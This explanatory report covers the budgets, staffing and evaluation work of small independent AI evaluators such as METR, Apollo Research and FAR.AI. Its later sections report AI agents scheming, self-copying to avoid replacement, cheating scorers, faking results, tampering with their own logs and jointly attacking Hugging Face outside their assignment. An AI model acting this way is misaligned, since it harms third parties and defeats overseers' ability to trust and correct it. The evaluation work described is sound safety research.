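# What small independent AI evaluation and alignment organisations produce relative to their budgets

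## The organisations, and what budget, output and reliance mean

Independent AI evaluation organisations are research groups that test AI systems and develop ways to test them, but don't belong to governments or to the companies that build the systems. Those covered here are small, with tens of staff at most. Their work appears in the safety reports of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), and government bodies in Britain and the European Union pay for some of it. METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and EleutherAI supply much of the record. "Independent" refers to who owns these organisations, and people dispute whether a group that needs a developer's permission to see its models can judge that developer freely.

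An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a system a long programming task and record whether it finishes, or put it in a situation where deceiving its user would be advantageous and record whether it does so.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a model's public release, so outsiders can run one only if the developer gives them access. In its questionnaire answers, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it began allowing this with GPT-4. It has since let outside teams, including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, apply their own methods to early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from before its release. OpenAI said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model,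 but OpenAI itself decides which findings are relevant.

### Four organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team was testing frontier models before it was a separate legal entity; the list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and in December, according to METR's updates, it took its present name and became a standalone nonprofit. Between those two dates, it published its case for responsible scaling policies, under which a developer plans stronger safeguards in advance and ties them to measured levels of capability. METR says many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea.

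Most of METR's research has measured the capabilities of AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. More recently, it has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would notice. Donations fund most of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies and declines gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does take government money, including funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and payment from the European AI Office for technical assistance.

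Apollo Research launched in London on 29 May 2023 with a narrower subject. Its founders wanted to detect strategic deception, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The field now mostly calls this scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. At launch, Apollo announced a starting team of eight and named Rethink Priorities, a research charity, as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers donations for a project without charitable status, so that the project can begin work before it has a board, accounts and tax exemption. Apollo expected to leave its sponsor within six to twelve months and had not decided what form it would then take. It was already considering becoming a for-profit, but said that it was wary of the incentives this would bring and that, ideally, philanthropic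 or public money would pay for everything.

Apollo Research stayed with the sponsor for more than two and a half years. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose, because it expected demand for its work to exceed what a nonprofit could meet (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company took money from investors and bought the intellectual property it needed from the old nonprofit, at a price based on an outside firm's valuation. It also reserved two board seats, one of which did not yet exist, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Apollo Research (2024) had earlier listed as one of its three official advisers.

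Any comparison of Apollo's output with its spending needs to separate its work as a nonprofit from its work as a company since January 2026, although philanthropy still supports its governance work and part of its research. Its best-known work comes from the nonprofit period. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the group tested OpenAI's o1 model before public release in 2024, and in the same year published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. The company is also developing Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Its research has moved from testing for scheming towards what Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) calls the "Science of Scheming", an attempt to understand whether and how scheming will arise in future systems.

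FAR.AI also began under a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, in 2022, then incorporated that October as a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. It does the widest range of work of the four. It conducts technical research, tests models before release, advises developers and governments, makes grants and runs conferences. Unlike METR, it takes money from developers. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical and caps revenue from them at 10% of its annual total.

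Two nonprofits with similar aims have drawn opposite conclusions about payment. METR regards independent funding as part of what keeps its research accurate, while FAR.AI argues that working for a private company for free subsidises it. Both points seem right, and neither organisation's policy resolves the other's concern. The two are also connected, as the personal web page of FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, listed a seat on METR's board in 2025.

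Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Volunteers built and released a large training dataset, the Pile, and then a series of language models when almost none were available to the public. EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. In announcing the change, it said that most contributors could not sustain frontier research on top of a forty-hour job, and that many core members had left for other jobs or started their own companies. Volunteers and outside collaborators still work beside the paid staff, and EleutherAI says its Discord server does not strongly distinguish between them. EleutherAI's main contribution to evaluation is the Evaluation Harness, free software for running tests on language models. The institute also studies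 how models learn and develops safeguards for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

### Budget and output

Budget here means what an organisation spends in a year. US nonprofits report it in Form 990, a yearly return that also covers revenue and senior pay, and FAR.AI posts its returns for 2022 to 2024. Early budgets are harder to trace when the money passed through a fiscal sponsor, as FAR.AI's did for most of 2022. FAR.AI refers readers to the sponsor's return and audited accounts for that period. The same problem probably applies to Apollo's years as a nonprofit, when it did nearly all of the work it is known for.

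A commitment is money that a donor has promised, often over several years, and it is easy to confuse with a budget. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Treating that sum as a year's spending would give a badly wrong estimate of what its work costs.

The other is an in-kind contribution, which is something of value other than money that a supporter gives for free. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they meter model use. Anthropic has gone further since October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment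 teams. People in this position are usually called embedded evaluators. METR's assessment depends on the office and computers, though METR did not pay for them. EleutherAI's volunteers pose the same accounting problem, since the institute doesn't pay for their hours.

Output means the evaluations, methods, software and papers that an organisation produces. A count of public reports will miss some of this work, and readers cannot fully check the quality of what is published. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements with clients and says that it often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. METR published its top-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

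Much of the published output is also a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. A developer can run the Evaluation Harness without giving EleutherAI anything, and a rival of Anthropic can read METR's report for free. Each user therefore has a reason to let someone else pay. This is one explanation for why donors fund so much of this work, and it makes an organisation's revenue a poor guide to how much others use its work. Apollo's monitoring product is different because Apollo can withhold it from those who do not pay.

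Even a complete count of output overstates what an organisation adds if someone else would have done the same work at about the same time. Counterfactual output is the part that nobody else would have produced. Nobody can observe it directly, so claims about it rest on comparison and judgement.

### Four degrees of reliance

To say that developers and governments "use" this work covers a good deal, from a footnote to a signed agreement. Four degrees are worth keeping apart, each with an example:

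- Someone cites the work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a statement for a US Senate forum on AI, referred to Apollo's demonstration that a language model can deceive its users under pressure, and so did the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission in a speech.
- Someone uses the method. The outside evaluations of GPT-5 that OpenAI describes included METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
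- The work changes a decision. METR made recommendations on the risk experiments for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and in October 2025 published them with an account of OpenAI's follow-up.
- A rule or contract requires the work. The UK's AI safety institute contracted Apollo to build evaluations of models' capacity for deception.

The gpt-oss case is the least certain of these. It shows a developer responding to outside advice about its tests, but not delaying or changing a release because of what outsiders found. Delays or changes of that kind would matter most, but they are hard to document because usually only the developer knows what it would otherwise have done.

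A contract may bind a developer less than it appears to. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). Apollo's part, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Terms like these give evaluators access and some freedom to publish, but agreeing to let evaluators in does not commit a developer to follow their recommendations.

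A piece of work also need not pass through the four degrees in order. Apollo had its British government contract within a year of its founding, when it had about fifteen staff. Developers adopted METR's idea of tying safeguards to capability although no contract required it, and this may have affected their conduct more than any single commissioned test.

### Why the large use the small

It is not obvious why frontier developers and governments use work from these four small organisations. Developers employ far more researchers than the four combined, and they have the models, computing power and internal records. Governments can hire staff and write laws.

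Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. So it shows the information to outsiders and has them publish evidence and conclusions. It asks that evaluators be expert in assessing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. OpenAI, in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, called outside testing "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

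Less flattering reasons are also possible. Both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside assessors. ITPro reported OpenAI's agreements as a response to political pressure, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR also does not charge developers for its assessments.

How a small organisation's output should be compared with its budget depends on which of these reasons matters most. If developers mainly want expertise, they could hire the experts, and the small groups are useful only as long as they know something that the developers do not. The European AI Office's contract with METR, for help with methods of assessing loss-of-control risk, looks like a purchase of expertise. If developers want an outsider's judgement, they cannot produce it internally however much they spend, and a few outsiders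 with the right access may be worth more than a large department. But if they mostly want the appearance of scrutiny, a thin report would serve them nearly as well as a thorough one, and frequent use of an organisation would be weak evidence that its work is good. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews, and that both had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

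## What they spend and how many people they employ

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, the latest year for which its tax return was public in late August 2026. The latest return FAR.AI had posted by then covers the same year. Both have since announced funding commitments in the tens of millions of dollars, so they are probably spending much more now, but outsiders will learn how much only from later returns. A US nonprofit whose year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so its January spending may not become public for almost two years. Spending by Apollo and EleutherAI is harder to estimate, but before the recent fundraising, they and METR probably each spent less than $10 million a year.

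### METR's accounts for 2024

METR had revenue of $13,639,155 and expenses of $8,234,524 in 2024, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its Form 990. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and investment income made up the rest. METR reported no program service revenue, the category that covers fees and contract income. The European AI Office's payments, which METR describes as a small part of its income, therefore probably began later.

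METR's 2024 revenue exceeded its expenses by $5,404,631, exactly the amount of its net assets at the end of the year. It therefore began the year with no net assets, as expected for a group that had become a standalone nonprofit only in December 2023. The accounts of the Alignment Research Center, which METR was previously part of, presumably include the cost of its earlier work, such as the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The surplus would have covered only about eight months of spending at the 2024 rate.

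METR paid $1.1 million to officers and key employees and $3.0 million in other wages, together about half of its expenses. These figures may not cover the whole wage bill, because six of the eleven paid people named in METR's return also received a combined $457,601 from a related organisation. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation, which was probably the Alignment Research Center, although the summary doesn't name it.

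If the six earned all of that money for METR's work, the work cost at least $8.7 million, about 6% more than METR reported. The gap could be larger, because a nonprofit has to name only its officers and best-paid staff, and less senior people may have had the same arrangement. It could also be smaller, or zero, if some or all of the six were doing the other organisation's work when it paid them, for instance in the first months after the split.

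### Apollo and EleutherAI

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes the organisation's finances but gives no total. It reports that spending in each of the first three quarters of 2024 stayed within 3% of budget, and that Apollo had enough money for nine months on average, compared with its own minimum of six. Its income came from foundations and other donors, and from contracts with governments and frontier developers. Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure donations.

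Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo Research's startup costs in June 2023 and a further $2,178,700 for general support, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). Apollo had about fifteen staff within a year of its launch and hired five more in the second half of 2024. At $150,000 to $300,000 per person, fifteen to twenty people would have cost between $2 million and $6 million a year. This is an estimate from headcount, and Apollo's actual spending could fall outside this range.

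Apollo's own tax returns could not supply the missing information for this period, because its US foundation gained nonprofit status only in the last quarter of 2024. Until then, Apollo's money went through its fiscal sponsor.

Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute* lists EleutherAI's revenue as $2.8 million and its assets as $845,000. Holdings sells accounting and banking services to nonprofits, and its profile gives no year, expenses or underlying tax return. The revenue figure is enough to show that EleutherAI is small, but not to calculate what any piece of its work cost. If EleutherAI spends about as much as it takes in, its assets would last less than four months without new revenue.

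### Why revenue is a poor measure of spending

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR in 2026, is a useful comparison because four years of its tax returns are public. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists revenue of $22,060 and expenses of $2,922,498 for 2024. The revenue was less than a month's pay for Redwood's chief scientist, so expenses are a better measure of its budget that year.

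Redwood was spending money it had saved earlier. In 2021 it took in $13.9 million and spent $2.3 million. From 2021 to 2024 it raised $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million in total, but its revenue came close to its spending only in 2022. Large donations tend to arrive irregularly, while salaries are due every month, so a single year's revenue mostly reflects when donors gave. METR's 2024 revenue, which was two-thirds higher than its expenses, is a milder example.

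Redwood's expenses fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. Several technical staff left in 2023, but part of the fall came from the separation of Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that Redwood had been running and that became its own organisation. Siviq, a website that presents nonprofit filings in detail, lists $679,955 in transfers to the new entity in 2024, made up of a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of improvements to leased premises. Without these transfers, Redwood spent about $2.24 million, or around $374,000 for each of the six employees it reported.

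Redwood spent $842,174 on salaries and benefits. It also paid two cloud companies $473,103 for computing power and OpenAI $150,018 for access to its models, together about three-quarters of what it spent on employees. METR gets much of its model access free, so its tax return will show lower spending than Redwood's even where the two run similar experiments.

The table compares the public figures for the four organisations with Redwood's. The "Accounts" column covers a single year, but the last column includes sums that may cover several years.

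| Organisation | Accounts | Staff | Grants and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024: revenue $13.6 million, expenses $8.2 million; ProPublica | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff, November 2026; METR | About $17 million, announced October 2024, and about $71 million, announced August 2026; both from METR |
| Apollo Research | No total in its update of December 2024; Apollo Research | About 20 at the end of 2024, if nobody left | $1.5 million in June 2023 and a further $2.2 million, from one donor; Open Philanthropy |
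| FAR.AI | 2024 return posted on its website; *We are committed to transparency* | 15 researchers in January 2026, with a plan for more than 30 | Over $30 million, committed in 2025; both figures from FAR.AI |
| EleutherAI | Revenue $2.8 million, year not stated; Holdings | Paid staff and volunteers | None in the Holdings profile |
| Redwood Research | 2024: revenue $22,060, expenses $2.9 million; ProPublica | 6 employees in 2024; Siviq | $9,659 in contributions in 2024; ProPublica |

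### Money promised since 2024

METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. In 2024 the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the policy research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

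METR reported $13.6 million in total contributions for 2024, so at least $3.4 million of its $17 million share of the grant must fall outside that year's revenue. Some of the rest is probably included, and adding the grant to the 2024 revenue would count that money twice. The public figures don't show how much this is.

The $71 million that METR announced in August 2026 is even harder to turn into an annual budget, because the entry in METR's *Updates* doesn't specify how many years the money has to last. Over two years it would come to about $35 million a year, and over five years to about $14 million. The entry lists what the money will fund, which is studies of autonomous capabilities and of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors), evaluations of monitoring systems, risk assessments and investigations of incidents.

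METR had around 35 employees before it secured the $71 million, according to Business Standard, citing Business Insider. At Redwood's 2024 cost per employee, 35 people would cost about $13 million a year, and the $71 million would last about five years. METR probably spends more than $13 million, since it is trying to hire and has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, so the money will probably run out sooner. A reasonable guess for its spending in the near future seems to be $15 million to $30 million a year, roughly two to four times what it spent in 2024, but this can't be checked until a return for 2026 is public.

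FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would use the funding commitments to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers over the following year and to set up a team working on technical governance, which includes ways of checking developers' safety claims. It also planned to support more than twenty fellows a year, hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two, and run hackathons and specialist meetings. Dividing FAR.AI's whole budget by its number of papers and evaluations would overstate the cost of its research, because some of the money pays for training fellows and holding events.

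FAR.AI did not divide the $30 million by year either. It set goals for 2028, which suggests the money covers about three years, at a little over $10 million a year, but donors may have promised it on quite different schedules.

Several of these organisations share donors. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and FAR.AI, and Coefficient Giving has funded both FAR.AI and Apollo. If a few large donors cut their funding, several budgets could therefore shrink at once. FAR.AI's supporters also include the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute funds METR, so adding the institute's spending to METR's would count that grant twice.

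### Counting people

A headcount is usually more recent than a tax return, but the organisations don't all count the same people. METR's figure of 35 covers all employees. In November 2026 METR named 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, plus its leadership and policy staff, which fits a total of 35 or slightly more. FAR.AI's figure of 15 covered only researchers, so it excludes the people who run its events, grants and offices. FAR.AI also works with independent contractors, according to *We are committed to transparency*, and some of them may do research without appearing in a count of employees.

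Redwood's six employees include a researcher who left in July 2024, because a Form 990 counts everyone on the payroll at any time in the year. They don't include a contractor whom Redwood paid $105,000 to manage research. The figure therefore slightly overstates the size of the team at the end of the year and understates the number of people who did its work. At an organisation this small, one or two such cases can change the cost per person considerably.

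People also move between these groups. METR's technical staff in November 2026 included Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist in 2024. Tao Lin worked for Redwood in 2022 and METR in 2024. When METR hires from Redwood, its headcount rises, but the number of people doing independent research on AI risk stays the same. For donors who want more of this work in total, the combined headcount is a better measure of success than one group's growth.

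A common shortcut, dividing the latest spending by the latest headcount, understates the cost per employee when an organisation has grown between the two dates. For METR, it gives about $235,000 per person ($8.2 million divided by 35). Several METR researchers earned about that much in 2024, and the full cost of employing them also includes office space and computers.

### What governments have

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much larger than any of the four. DSIT, the government department responsible for it, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute gives the same staff figure and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. It has at least two and a half times as many technical staff as METR (25) and FAR.AI (15 researchers) combined. In a 2026 job advertisement,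 *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute called itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI. This is a recruitment claim, but the staff figures support "largest" among the organisations compared here.

The United States has put much less money into its equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committees to ask for more funding. According to their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress had appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST the year before, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. NIST's *Budget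 Updates and Discussion* (2026) currently lists $11.0 million for CAISI. The two figures may count slightly different things.

On either figure, the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's center, is only a fifth to a third larger than METR's spending in 2024. The $71 million committed to METR is more than six times CAISI's annual budget. Even spread over three years, that money alone would give METR about $24 million a year, more than twice what CAISI has now. The contrast between a well-funded state and a poor charity fits Britain, where the government's institute has several times METR's technical staff, but it doesn't currently fit the United States.

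CAISI's budget doesn't include the help it can get from the rest of NIST, which has about another $45 million for AI research and measurement. A charity of METR's size has no parent agency, so it has to pay for its own lawyers, accountants and security or persuade someone else to provide them.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that the United States could have a proper capacity to anticipate and respond to AI developments for the price of one F-35A fighter jet. It wants Congress to raise CAISI's appropriation and create a foundation that could pay for recruitment and partnerships with industry. It also suggests that the government move existing money within NIST or use a Commerce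 Department fund for non-recurring expenses.

The budget request for the 2027 fiscal year would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, though Congress has the final say. NIST tied the increase to faster innovation and wider adoption of American AI abroad, so not all of the extra money would go to the kind of testing METR does. If METR spent its $71 million over two and a half years, its annual budget would be about the same as the $28 million requested for CAISI.

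## Evaluations and investigations carried out on developers' systems

Published staffing figures for this work are small. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face, and four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up its research. Independent organisations at first mostly tested individual models, often just before release. Since late 2025 METR has put more effort into work inside the developers, where it reads draft risk reports, tests unreleased models and questions staff.

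### Tests of individual models

METR lists fifteen reports on particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. OpenAI's models appear in nine of the twelve and Anthropic's in five. METR produced the other three without the developers' involvement. They cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which are open-weight, so METR didn't need permission. None of the fifteen covers a model from Google or Meta.

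In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, which probably had fewer safety restrictions. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) and answered a questionnaire about risk. In its summary, METR doesn't say how many people did the evaluation or how long it took.

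METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement.

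METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and relied little on the measurement it is best known for.

METR also took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had caught it cheating and concealing things, so METR thought OpenAI would probably catch more serious tendencies too. METR added that better behaviour in a future model could be a worse sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It thought a test before release couldn't settle whether this had happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

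OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its evaluation. METR said their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published its summary on 22 September 2026.

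Apollo had already encountered the problem of models recognising tests. In December 2024 it published the results of six tests in which scheming would help a model reach a goal that Apollo had given it. In one, the model found evidence that its developers planned to replace it, and it had an opportunity to copy itself elsewhere. Five models, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, schemed in at least one of the tests. Once o1 had deceived its users, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

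OpenAI included Apollo's findings in o1's system card and released the model. The tests were good evidence that these models could scheme, which few people had shown before. They were much weaker evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use, because Apollo told the models to pursue a goal and put them in situations that rewarded scheming.

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied a possible way to reduce scheming. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles against covert action before they acted. The two organisations compared the models before and after this training on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed from the training material. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from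 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The researchers could not rule out that part of the fall in covert action came from the models suspecting a test. The models often remarked in their chain of thought that somebody might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert action less likely. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't, and the study could not measure how much worse. Apollo also could not have done this work alone, since only OpenAI could train o3.

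FAR.AI needed much less help for its 2025 Attempt to Persuade evaluation, because it could run it on models available to any customer. FAR.AI asked one model to change the mind of another, which played a human user, over several turns of conversation. The topics included conspiracy theories, controversial questions and plainly harmful acts. A third model judged whether the first was attempting to persuade. The evaluation measured whether a model would try to persuade, while previous research had mostly measured whether persuasion worked. Measuring attempts matters because a developer can train a model to refuse even if it can't make the model less persuasive.

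FAR.AI found that many leading models were often willing to argue for harmful positions, and that jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety training) could make them more willing. Because FAR.AI used simulated users, the results do not show whether the arguments would convince real people.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that use evidence about its models and safeguards to argue that the risk of a catastrophe is low. METR has published five reviews of these reports or parts of them since October 2025. Reviewing an argument takes different skills from testing a model, because the reviewer has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the developer has left something out.

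The first review, by METR (2025), covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic called "very low but not negligible". Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment and said it had never had so much access in an evaluation.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published its next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and expected the public report to change in the same way. According to the full review (METR, 2026), METR used not only what Anthropic had written but also its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from evaluations it had not released.

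The May 2026 review was the most critical of the three. It covered the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

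METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but by then its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. An outside review that checked only the conclusion would have missed this gap in the report's evidence.

Anthropic responded with proposed changes, which METR assessed in an updated review. METR asked readers to use the original review because it judged the report as Anthropic first wrote it. METR expected the public report to follow the proposed changes in substance. This is a fairly clear example of an outsider causing a developer to correct its published reasoning, but the correction did not affect whether Anthropic released or kept using the model.

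One of METR's objections in May was that Anthropic's argument addressed the complete automation of research, when AI could speed research up a great deal before that happened. This objection became more important later in the year. In October and November, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other again on automated research.

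### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026 METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and in May it published the results as its first Frontier Risk Report. The four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. This considerably widened METR's work, since its list of model evaluations did not include Google or Meta.

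METR also studied a different subject, whether AI agents working inside a company could deliberately harm it. That depends on what the agents can do, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. METR measured capability using four of its own benchmarks and two others, eight open-ended tasks, and information from the companies. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

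For evidence on whether agents would try, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents and describes agents that broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. The collection shows that this behaviour occurs at several companies, but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents the companies missed or how many ordinary tasks went well.

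METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or sustained it against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

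Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but not all the evidence it saw. The arrangement probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, since each could keep its secrets from the other three.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. That is METR's opinion of its own work, although few outsiders have had comparable access. More usefully, the report says METR could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR now thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model at its release, because a developer's staff may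 use a model for months before the public can. METR has separately tested the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. A day later it agreed with OpenAI to investigate an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had carried out that month during a test of their hacking ability.

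*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

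The return visits gave the investigators much more complete evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their second draft that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and covered the agents that had used the main message board. The investigators estimated that the final set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. If they had stopped after two days as planned, they would have described a sample that OpenAI had selected.

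They found that around 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had managed to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. An unintended flaw in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and these agents worked together to cheat the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

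At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. This is worrying for anyone who investigates such incidents, because the transcripts were the main evidence. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had falsified records on a large scale without leaving signs, but they could not rule this out.

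Another weakness was that the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an internal research model. The investigators saw no sign that their AI analysts had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have detected it.

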